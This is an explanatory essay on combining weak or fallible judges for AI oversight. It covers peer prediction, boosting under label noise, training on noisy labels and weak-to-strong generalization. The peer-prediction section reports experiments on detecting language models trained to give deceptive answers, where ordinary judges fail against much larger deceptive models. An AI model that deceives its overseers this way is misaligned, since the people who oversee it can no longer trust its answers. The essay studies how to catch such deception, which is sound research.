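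Ai and colleagues found that a version of the rule did worse than majority voting when applied to language models. In a simulation of four independent judges with competences from 0.6 to 0.9 and two possible answers, it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the majority and 91.4% for the best weights. They suggest that models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people. However, they calculated the models' predictions instead of asking for them, using how often one model gave an answer when another model gave its own, averaged over all questions. Such averages cannot show whether a particular question misleads most models, so we don't know whether a model asked directly could predict which mistake the others would make.

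Ai and colleagues also tested an inverse rule, which compares the votes with those expected if the other models had given different answers. It was right on 73.3% of the UltraFeedback pairs, one percentage point more than majority voting but slightly less than voting with their estimated weights.

### Peer prediction

Asking for predictions does not stop people from lying. A respondent could predict the others honestly and then answer the question at random. *Peer prediction*, which economists developed to reward honest answers that nobody can check, avoids this by leaving the predictions to someone else. In the version that Qiu and colleagues adapt to language models, scoring works as follows:

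1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, the predictor, estimates the probability of participant B's answer without seeing any of the others.
3. The predictor sees participant A's answer and estimates the probability of B's answer again.
4. A's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first, added up over all the participants in B's place.

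If A's answer raises a predictor's probability for B's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, A gains log 2.5, or about 0.9. An informative answer makes the others easier to predict, since someone who has solved a problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The predictor is rewarded separately for accurate probabilities.

If the participants and the predictor share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives participants a greater reward. Qiu and colleagues consider the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, so they also prove an approximate version for large groups whose members' beliefs may differ but come from the same distribution.

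Honest answers can still be wrong, and if most participants share a misconception, an answer that repeats it predicts the others' answers well and earns a high score. The scoring also has the same symmetry as Dawid and Skene's method. If all participants swapped yes and no, and the predictor came to expect this, every score would stay the same. The theorems cover only participants who lie on their own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

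In their main experiment, the method recovered most of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost when they trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To recover it, they trained the model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones, using 120,000 pairs and no answer key. The predictor had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Using a model with 7 billion parameters as an ordinary judge of the answers worked less well.

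In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predictor. These results suggest that a weak model can help catch lies it could not recognise by reading the answers. In the training experiment, however, only one of the four participants was told to deceive, so its answers stood out from the rest, which would not happen with a mistake that most of the participants shared.

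## Does boosting show that weak judges can always be combined?

Weighted voting takes the panel as given, whereas *boosting*, a family of machine-learning algorithms, also selects the panel's members. It combines many classification rules that are each slightly better than chance into one accurate rule, and people often cite it as proof that weak judges are good enough.

In the late 1980s, Kearns and Valiant asked whether an algorithm that can always find a rule slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that finds a nearly perfect rule. Schapire (1990) proved that it can in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*. His method changes the items between runs of the algorithm. It trains a first rule on ordinary items, a second on a mixture of items on which the first is right only half the time, and a third on items where the first two disagree, then labels each item by majority vote of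 the three. Kearns had already argued convincingly against simply running the algorithm many times and taking a majority vote.

If each of the three rules has an error rate of at most α on the items used to train it, their majority vote has an error rate of at most 3α² − 2α³. For α = 0.4 this is 0.352, the same as for a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right with probability 0.6. Schapire's method therefore achieves this bound without assuming that the rules err independently, and applying the method repeatedly to its own results makes the error as small as desired.

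### How AdaBoost works

The best-known boosting algorithm is AdaBoost, which Schapire later developed with Yoav Freund. It starts with a set of items whose correct labels are known, gives them all the same weight, and repeats three steps:

1. Train a rule that does well on the weighted items, or pick one from a pool. Its error ε is the share of the total weight that lies on items it gets wrong.
2. Give the rule a voting weight of ½ log((1 − ε)/ε).
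3. Multiply the weight of every item the rule got wrong by √((1 − ε)/ε), and divide the weight of every item it got right by the same number.

After T rounds, a weighted vote of the T rules labels each item. The voting weights are half the best weights for independent judges, except that ε is now the error rate on the reweighted items. Halving every voting weight doesn't change the result. Under the new item weights from step 3, the rule just added has an error of exactly one half, so the next rule can beat chance only by correctly labeling some items that this one got wrong.

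Suppose that every rule has an edge of at least γ, meaning that ε is at most 1/2 − γ. The share of training items that the final vote gets wrong is then at most

exp(−2γ²T).

To see why, let each of m items start with a weight of 1. Each round multiplies the total weight by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is at most exp(−2γ²). If the final vote gets an item wrong, the votes against its correct label were at least as heavy as the votes for it, so the item ends with a weight of at least 1. The number of such items therefore can't exceed the total weight, which after T rounds is at most m × exp(−2γ²T).

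With γ = 0.05, about 1,400 rules bring the bound on training error below one in a thousand, so their vote gets all of 1,000 training items right. Hoeffding's bound has the same form for independent judges who are each right with probability 0.55. But the proof for AdaBoost relies on having the correct labels and finding a rule with an edge in every round, not on independence.

### An edge under every weighting

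That second requirement is much stronger than being right on 55% of items. After many rounds, most of the weight may lie on a few hard items, and the next rule must be right on 55% of that weight too. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, define a weak learning algorithm as one that finds a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ for *every* weighting of the items. Schapire's 1990 proof has the same condition, and he points out that the result can fail without it. Kearns and Valiant had found a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn slightly better than chance, but not accurately, when all inputs are equally likely. A benchmark measures a judge's average accuracy under only one weighting of the items, so it cannot establish the condition.

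For a fixed pool of judges, Freund and Schapire use game theory to show what the condition implies. The game uses a table with a row for each judge and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the judge is wrong about the item and 0 if the judge is right. One player picks a judge and wants a 0, while an opponent picks an item and wants a 1. Either player can choose at random by putting weights on the judges or on the items. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the expected result under best play is the same number v whichever player reveals their weights first.

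Suppose the opponent reveals the item weights first. The other player answers with the judge who has the lowest error under those weights. If the pool satisfies the condition, that error is at most 1/2 − γ whatever the weights are, so v is at most 1/2 − γ.

Now suppose the judge weights are chosen first. Since v is still at most 1/2 − γ, there is a weighting under which the judges who are wrong on any given item hold at most 1/2 − γ of the weight. The weighted vote is therefore right on every item, by a margin of at least 2γ of the total weight.

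The converse is easier to prove. If a weighted vote is right on every item by that margin, then under any weighting of the items, the judges' weighted average accuracy is at least 1/2 + γ, so at least one judge is at least that accurate.

So the two conditions are equivalent. To assume that a pool of judges is "weak" in the boosting sense is to assume that some weighted vote of those judges is right about everything. AdaBoost is a way of finding that vote, so it works only if such a vote exists.

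### How one shared mistake breaks the condition

In this example, all three judges are right on 60% of the items, but all are wrong on item E.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| Judge 2 | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| Judge 3 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| Majority | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |

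If all the weight is on E, every judge has an error of 100%, so the pool fails the condition. Reversing some judges' verdicts would not help, because all three are right on D and wrong on E. Any weights, positive or negative, that give the right answer on one give the wrong answer on the other.

If AdaBoost adds the three judges in order, the share of the weight on E rises from 20% to 34% over three rounds. No judge is then right on more than half the weight, so the algorithm has to stop. Its vote is right on the other four items, so combining the judges was still worthwhile, but perfect accuracy is no longer guaranteed. The panel of nine language models that were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs fails the condition in the same way.

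### Boosting needs the correct labels

AdaBoost also requires information about which items each rule got wrong. In scalable oversight, developers use weak judges because they don't have that information for most items.

Using the majority's verdicts as labels would not make up for the lack of correct ones. In the example, all three judges agree with the majority on E, so AdaBoost would count them as right and lower E's weight. If AdaBoost succeeded, its final vote would reproduce the majority's labels, including the mistakes.

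A developer could instead boost on items with known answers and use the resulting panel to judge the rest. The bound covers only the training items, but Freund and Schapire note that standard learning theory extends it to new items of the same kind, given enough training data. That extension does not cover harder items, on which the judges may do no better than chance.

### Boosting with noisy labels

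Boosting can still work when some labels are wrong, but the noise limits the accuracy it can guarantee. In the simplest model, each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, below one half. In *Boosting in the presence of noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) gave an algorithm whose error, measured against the true labels, can be made arbitrarily close to η. They also proved that no efficient booster can guarantee a lower error if it treats the weak learning algorithm as a black box, assuming that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. With 20% of labels wrong, an efficient black-box booster can therefore guarantee about 80% accuracy, but no more.

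The difficulty comes from imbalanced data. Suppose 5% of items are truly positive and 10% of labels are wrong. A rule that calls everything negative is right 95% of the time, so a weak learning algorithm may return that rule, which doesn't identify any positives. To prevent this, the booster has to supply a set of items in which about half are truly positive. But even among the items labelled positive, only 32% are truly positive, because mislabelled negatives outnumber correctly labelled positives.

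Kalai and Servedio's booster avoids the limit and can reach any accuracy despite the noise, if every rule it is given has a covariance with the truth that exceeds zero by some fixed amount. Covariance is proportional to Youden's J, so this condition excludes rules that accept or reject everything.

AdaBoost performs badly with noisy labels because it keeps raising the weight of items whose labels its rules contradict, and every good rule contradicts a wrong label. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that the problem affects a broad class of boosters, including some designed to tolerate noise. For any such booster and any noise rate above zero, they constructed a set of four items, two of them identical, that the booster learns easily from clean labels. With noise, it gets two of the four wrong. The correct vote would classify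 one item by a wide margin, which the booster penalises heavily on mislabelled copies of that item. The booster therefore chooses a different vote, which misclassifies the identical pair. Stopping training early does not prevent these errors.

Boosters that group items by the rules' answers, instead of adding up votes, can learn these same sets perfectly at noise rates below one quarter. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the restriction to weighted votes, not to the boosting algorithms or the quantities they minimise. For a panel of judges, the method of combining verdicts can therefore matter as much as the method of calculating weights.

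Uniform noise is a poor model of a judge who finds some items harder than others. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2021) lets the probability of a wrong label vary from item to item, as long as it never exceeds some η below one half. This assumes the judge beats chance on every item, so it excludes misleading items. To avoid training on excessively noisy data, the algorithm leaves out items on which many of its rules already agree, but it brings them back if its error on them is too high.

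The final rule's error, now measured against the noisy labels, comes close to η, the noise rate on the worst items. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong on a tenth of the items and 2% are wrong on the rest. About 5% of all labels are then wrong, but the algorithm guarantees only that the final rule will disagree with at most about 30% of all labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove, again under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient black-box booster can offer a substantially better general guarantee, even when the average noise is far below η.

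Researchers have also studied *agnostic* boosting, which makes no assumption about how the labels arise. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduced the number of labelled items it needs, and *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) made a method that needs similarly few items much faster. Agnostic boosting aims to match the supplied labels about as well as the best available rule does. If a judge supplies those labels and its mistakes follow a pattern, a rule that repeats the mistakes may match the labels best.

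### Finding judges who succeed where the others fail

Boosting does help in choosing which judges to add to a panel. In the example with five items, suppose a fourth judge is right only on A, B and E, and a fifth only on C, D and E. Both are 60% accurate, like the first three. If each new judge gets two votes and each old judge gets one, the panel is right on every item. With equal votes, it would still get E wrong by three votes to two.

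AdaBoost would select the fourth judge by itself, because this judge has 71% accuracy under the item weights AdaBoost had reached when it ran out of useful judges. A judge who was right on everything except E would have 80% accuracy with the items weighted equally, but only 66% under AdaBoost's weights. A developer who recruits by average accuracy would pick the judge who misses E, and that judge cannot correct the panel's remaining mistake. To recruit by weighted accuracy instead, she needs correct labels for at least some of the items that her panel gets wrong.

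Recent work applies parts of this idea to language models, usually with correct labels. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts AdaBoost to train a series of weak models on easy questions with known answers, with each model's training weighted towards the words earlier models got wrong. The combined models then label hard questions to train a stronger model. In tests of generalisation from easy to hard questions, the method improved the weak models' combined performance by up to 6% and the stronger model's by up to about 2.4%. These gains are useful but fall far short of the near-perfect accuracy that boosting guarantees when its condition holds.

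*JURIST* (2026) trains a judge of computer programs on weighted examples, choosing the weights so that the judge does well on a separate set of examples. In use, the judge gets only the problem and the candidate programs, but its training depends on unit tests to show which programs work.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) replaces the requirement of being right more than half the time with a much lower one. Its procedure repeatedly samples answers from a model, keeps the correct ones, and sends the questions without a correct answer to a weak labeller. The labeller must answer at least a share β of *any* set of questions correctly, but β can be as small as 1%. The model then trains on the kept answers and the labeller's. In theory, the error falls to ε after a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε)/β.

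Such a low β is enough because the procedure assumes a perfect check of the model's own answers. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that β may drop sharply once only the hardest questions remain. They hope to avoid this by letting people correct the improving model's nearly right answers instead of writing answers from scratch.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with another copy of the model as the labeller. After five rounds on school mathematics problems, training only on the model's own correct answers gave 37.1% accuracy on new problems. Adding the labeller's answers to random questions raised this to 42.0%, and concentrating the labeller on questions the model had failed raised it to 44.6%. On programming problems, concentrating on failures improved results on the training questions but not on new ones. The experiments used known answers or program tests both to check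 the model's work and to select the labeller's answers. They therefore support boosting's principle of concentrating on failures, but not the idea that boosting can work without correct labels.

Some methods combine judges without labels. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rewards from language-model judges that scored its answers against a list of criteria. Averaging the judges' scores worked no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed worked better than using any one judge on tests of medical and scientific questions. The combined judges had complementary strengths, which boosting also relies on, but leaving out disagreements cannot remove a mistake on which all the judges agree.

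Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, use repeated comparisons to pick the best of several candidate solutions. They prove that, as in Condorcet's theorem, this works without labels if repeated comparisons are independent and the judge does better than chance on every pair of a good and a bad candidate.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. The selection method of Sunkaraneni and colleagues reached 76.4%. In another test on the same benchmark, with candidates from Qwen3.6-27B, the judge's edge was only 0.04, and selection recovered 24% of the possible gain. When the judge was given more information about the code repository, its edge rose to 0.09 and selection recovered 40%. The candidates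 were the same, so the improvement came from the added information.

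## Can a model trained on noisy labels average the errors out?

AdaBoost needs correct labels, and voting needs many verdicts on the same item. A developer with neither can still collect one fallible verdict on each of many thousands of items and train a model on them. If the model treats similar items alike, it can learn the majority verdict within each group of similar items.

### Training as a vote between rules

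Suppose a judge mislabels every item with the same probability η, independently of everything else. A developer has two rules for labelling new items, one always correct and the other wrong on 5% of items. Where the rules agree, the training labels don't help choose between them. Where they disagree, each label is a vote for one of them and is right with probability 1 − η. Picking the rule that matches more labels is therefore a majority vote that satisfies both of Condorcet's premises.

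If all labels are correct, a single item on which the rules disagree is enough to show which rule is correct, and about 90 random items give a 99% chance of including one. If 45% of the labels are wrong (η = 0.45), she needs about 540 such items for the same confidence, the same as the number of votes needed from any judge who is right 55% of the time. The rules disagree on only one item in twenty, so she needs about 10,800 labelled items, 120 times as many.

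More generally, a rule whose true error rate is e disagrees with a share

η + (1 − 2η)e

of the noisy labels. The noise shrinks the difference between any two rules by a factor of 1 − 2η but never changes their order. Since the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with its inverse square, noise multiplies the amount of data needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 2.8 at η = 0.2, 25 at η = 0.4 and 100 at η = 0.45. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved a bound with this factor in 1988 for learners that choose from a finite set of rules. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so the learner can consider a great many.

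When a developer has a fixed amount of data, noisy labels lower the model's accuracy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed randomly chosen labels in a set of reviews and trained three older language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With 20% of labels reversed, no model lost more than four percentage points of accuracy. With 40% reversed, Llama-2-7B fell from 94.1% to 85.1%, GPT-2 from 91.3% to 75.5%, and Qwen2-0.5B from 94.4% to 57.7%. The paper also reviews earlier work showing that neural networks learn the patterns most labels share before they memorise the exceptions, so stopping training early can limit the loss of accuracy.

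### Errors that depend on the item

The argument changes if the judge finds some items harder than others. Given unlimited labels, a model flexible enough to treat every item separately learns how often the judge gives each label to each item. Its top answer matches the judge's most common verdict, so it is wrong on every misleading item. The model is then as accurate as a vote over unlimited judgments of each item, and more data cannot improve it.

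A less flexible model pools items, so its accuracy depends on the judge's average competence over the items it treats as alike. Suppose a grader rejects 80% of the good essays written in dialect, which make up a tenth of all good essays, and accepts the other good essays. The grader then accepts 92% of good essays overall, so a model that ignores dialect learns to accept them all, correcting the grader's errors. A model that takes dialect into account learns to reject good essays written in it, and more labels only increase its confidence. Pooling can also introduce errors if the judge is right about a small group of items but wrong about most of the items that resemble them.

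Massart noise is an intermediate case, in which the error rate varies between items but each label is still more likely to be right than wrong. Given enough labels, a correct rule agrees with more of them than any rival rule does, but finding it can be computationally infeasible. An algorithm can correct for a uniform error rate because the noise shrinks every statistical pattern in the labels by the same factor, whereas a varying rate distorts some patterns more than others.

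In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found an efficient algorithm for learning rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Its error approaches η, the noise rate on the worst items, even if most items have almost no noise. Later work gave cryptographic evidence that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better in general. These are worst-case results, like the one for boosting with Massart noise, and ordinary data may be easier. But training isn't guaranteed to find the right rule, even if the judge beats chance on every item.

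### More labels per item or more items?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy several labels for each item or spread them over new items. Suppose each label is right slightly more than half the time and errors are independent. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies the judge's edge over chance by almost 1.5. By the inverse-square law, an item with three labels is then worth 1.5², or 2.25, items with one label. It costs three labels, so if items are free, labelling new ones is better. If obtaining an item costs as much as c labels, three labels per item are the better purchase when

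2.25/(c + 3) > 1/(c + 1),

which holds when c is above 0.6. A forty-page safety analysis probably costs more to produce than a quick verdict on it, so repeated labels would make sense there if the errors were independent.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis similarly found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that repeated labelling can be better than labelling new items when labels are noisy, and that it has a considerable advantage when the items themselves cost something. Relabelling the items with the most uncertain labels generally worked better than relabelling everything.

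Both conclusions depend on repeated labels adding new information. If a language model nearly always repeats its verdict, the extra labels are almost worthless, and the money is better spent on new items. Relabelling uncertain items also directs the budget to items the judge gets right only about half the time. Where it is right slightly less than half the time, the majority label will almost always be wrong given enough votes.

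### A hundred random labels for every correct one

In the best-known experiment on how much label noise a neural network can tolerate, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled images for each one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with α = 100 still recognised 91% of new digits, even though only about 11 of every 101 training labels were correct, compared with 10 by chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network was right about 85% of the time at α = 10. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the correct category was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time at α = 5.

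Adding noise never reduced the number of correct labels, which favored the network. But as the noise grew, the network needed more correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, from about 2,000 at α = 10 to 10,000 at α = 50. Counting the random labels too, the whole training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23-fold. The correct label's lead over each wrong one is 1/(1 + α), so the inverse-square law from the theory of voting predicts a factor of (51/11)², or about 21, which is close to the observed increase.

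Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured some wrong labels over others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one, but collapsed when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one. It made little difference whether the wrong labels favoured easily confused digits.

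Another test assigned the noisy labels either to the same 2,500 images that had correct labels or to new images. The results were essentially the same, which suggests that the balance of the labels was what mattered, at least when the errors were random.

### What does this imply for human feedback?

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack M. Davis, an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir debate whether training can give AI systems good behaviour. Simplicia cites the MNIST result, in which a network learned to recognise digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings would lead to catastrophe rather than just make a future AI system perform slightly worse.

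Doomimir never answers the question. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that the standard answer is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make regular, predictable errors that can be described briefly. On this view, a system that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn the errors too, because the best prediction of what raters will say includes their mistakes.

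One commenter thought the experiment counted against Yudkowsky, because relabelling a fixed share of one digit as another is also an error that can be described briefly, yet raising that share hardly reduced accuracy. Wentworth replied that this follows from how the experimenters scored the network. A network trained on images of 1s, a fifth of them labelled 7, learns to give the label 7 a probability of about 20%. Since the experimenters counted only its top answer, its accuracy should hardly change until the wrong label is as common as the right one, then drop to about 50%, and fall almost to zero beyond that. By Wentworth's reading of the graphs, accuracy did drop from nearly 90% to about 50% when the two labels were equally common. On his account, the errors that matter are those that raters make more often than not on an item, and the experimenters deliberately excluded them.

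The other commenter objected that the accuracy curves fall too soon. On ImageNet, accuracy declined steadily as noise increased, even though the correct label was always the most common. If only the most common label mattered, accuracy should have stayed flat.

The objection is fair, but a further result from Rolnick and colleagues probably explains the decline. They trained a small network on MNIST with a formula that averages exactly over all the random labels, as if each training step used infinitely many of them. Its accuracy didn't fall as noise increased. So a network learns the most common label when data is unlimited, and its accuracy falls with limited data because the most common label is harder to identify.

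Those losses are easy to see with small data sets. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) used 2,818 examples to train a model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a message. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. When each option's wrong labels all named the same other option, one the model already tended to confuse with it, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, although about 80% of the labels were still correct. Each result comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference.

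Wentworth's account fits the evidence better, and it weakens Simplicia's case considerably. In the MNIST experiment, the chance of each wrong label depended on the digit but not on the particular image, so there were no misleading images for the network to learn from. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about raters who usually fail on a recognisable kind of item. People also use language models differently, often sampling answers from them, so a model that has learned to give an error a probability of 20% may make that error a fifth of the time, even though its top answer is correct.

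Davis replied that an ideal learner's behaviour doesn't tell us what a real network learns. Training might lead the network to the rule the raters intended, even if the rule "say what the raters would say" fits the labels better. How long that preference can last depends on how simple the errors are. Suppose a learner starts out a million times more confident in the intended rule than in the rule that includes the raters' mistakes, and each rule gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it predicts. Each time the raters make the predicted mistake, the odds shift ninefold towards the rule that includes it. The learner favours that rule after seven such labels, or about 140 labels in total if 5% of items are misleading.

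If the mistakes follow no common rule, the learner has to learn a separate exception for each, and its initial preference can last much longer. The post *weak to strong generalization* (2025) predicts that a very strong model with a very weak teacher will eventually lose this preference and learn the teacher's errors.

### Students that surpass their teachers

The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from models that learn from a weaker model's labels and end up more accurate than the model that wrote them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study by OpenAI, used this as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new items. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, and trained another copy of the larger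 model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

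On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. The researchers think a large model already has a good grasp of the task from its earlier training, so the labels only need to indicate which of its abilities to use. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when the teacher's labels differ. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

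Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, and for a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. The task most like the one in this argument was predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Companies use such predictions to produce rewards. On this task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

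Wentworth and his opponent disagreed about this study too. Wentworth used rough figures from its graphs, with a teacher that is right 60% of the time and a student that agrees with the teacher on 90% of the items the teacher gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. The student is then wrong on 34% of all items, of which 28 percentage points are errors copied from the teacher and 6 are its own. His opponent pointed out that larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often. Both observations can be true. The student was right more often than its teacher, but most of the errors it still made were copied.

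### How neighbouring items correct a label

The teacher in such an experiment usually gives an item the same label every time, so its competence on each item is either 0 or 1, and repeated voting would correct nothing. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can do better by considering items together.

In one example, a teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A review that says "the incredible waste of money left me bored" gets the wrong label, but a paraphrase with "horrible" in place of "incredible" gets the right one. Two reviews are neighbours if each paraphrases the other. A student that gives neighbours the same label cannot copy the teacher's mistake on the first review without contradicting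 the correct label on the second. If most wrongly labelled items have enough correctly labelled neighbours, such a student will correct the teacher's mistakes when it fits the labels as well as possible.

The theory measures this with an expansion factor c. Roughly, any large enough set of correctly labelled items that the student gets right must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled items, and their share of the wrongly labelled items must be at least c times the set's share of the correctly labelled ones. If the teacher's error rate is α, below one half, and the student always treats neighbours alike, then under some further conditions

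student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2).

Without the neighbours, the best general bound is the disagreement plus α. When c exceeds 2/3, the last term is negative, so the student must be correct on some of the examples where it disagrees with the teacher.

Lang and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the reviews' meaning, with labels supplied by the two-word rule. They calculated the error rates separately for reviews that were actually negative and those that were actually positive.

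| Reviews that the teacher labelled | Estimated c | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where wrong labels had fewer suitable neighbours. It also did much better than chance on reviews containing neither "incredible" nor "horrible", which the teacher had not labelled. A student that only counts words would have no such success, because it could fit the labels perfectly by looking for those two words, and would then reproduce every mistake.

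*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory and attributes the correction to *overlap* items, which contain both an easy clue that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can use. The teacher labels these items correctly from the easy clue, and the student learns from those labels what the harder clue means. Without overlap items, the student has no correct labels from which to learn the harder clue.

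Other theories give the student further advantages. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations assume that the student has more capacity than the teacher, that training penalizes complex solutions, or that training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that, in a simplified model of learning, a student can improve with more data at the best possible rate even if its teacher does not improve at all.

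Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to surpass its teacher if it approximates the teacher's *posterior mean*. This is the average prediction of all the teachers that the training data could plausibly have produced. Averaging removes the quirks of one particular teacher but would keep any mistake that all the plausible teachers share.

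### When does a student copy its teacher's mistakes?

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) argues that a student inherits the teacher's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. In one example, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The paper's mathematics covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes the usual training of a whole neural network.

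The result suggests that a stronger student is not always better at correcting its teacher. A stronger student can represent more of the truth but also more of the teacher's mistakes. Whether it learns the mistakes depends on which of the two is easier for it to learn from the labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that train a model on easy items in the hope that it will answer hard ones truthfully, and methods that use no labels. They built data sets in which some other feature was more noticeable than whether a statement is true, data sets with unbalanced classes, and data sets that included questions without a clear answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

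An earlier study, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), constructed a case where success was impossible. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and a model without labels had no way to infer this. The study also recruited five people for a task that language models do much better than humans. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test items. Such labels contain little random error to average out, and prompting a model with them did not bring out its full ability.

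A student can also be misled when the new items differ from the teacher's training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of photographs of cows, usually in pastures, and camels, usually in deserts. A teacher may rely partly on the background and mislabel the minority of photographs in which it is unusual. In their model, the student always surpasses the teacher, given enough labels, if these photographs are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the new data. If they make up 40% of the teacher's data and 10% of the new data, and differ enough from the other photographs, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels.

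Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. When the teacher's data contained few unusual photographs, making the new data more balanced reduced the student's advantage, presumably because the new data then included more of the kind of item the teacher mislabelled. Retraining the student on the items where it was most confident, with a smaller penalty for contradicting the teacher, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. A similar mismatch probably arises in oversight whenever a judge learns from easy items with known answers and then labels hard ones.

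*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) highlights items in the teacher's blind spots on which the student becomes confidently wrong. A method that relies on the student's confident answers, like the one from Burns and colleagues, doesn't protect against these errors.

Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data, however much a developer has, can be insufficient to show whether her student is correcting mistakes or copying them. In their example, the teacher's answers rise with a feature that the student cannot represent. If the truth also rises with that feature, the student loses useful information, and its squared error is 4.25, compared with the teacher's 3.25. If the truth falls as the feature rises, the student discards a mistake, and its error is 8.25, compared with the teacher's 11.25. The items, the teacher's answers and the student's answers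 are the same in both cases, so the developer needs correct labels to tell them apart, though a small number may be enough.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) show in *Trust Functions* how much difference known answers can make. They trained a small network on questions with known answers from one multiple-choice test to predict, from a teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answer was correct. They then used the network to choose which of the teacher's labels to trust on other tests.

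| Training labels for the student | OLMo2-13B, taught by OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-14B, taught by Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random sample of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels that the filter trusts most | 80.9% | 87.1% |
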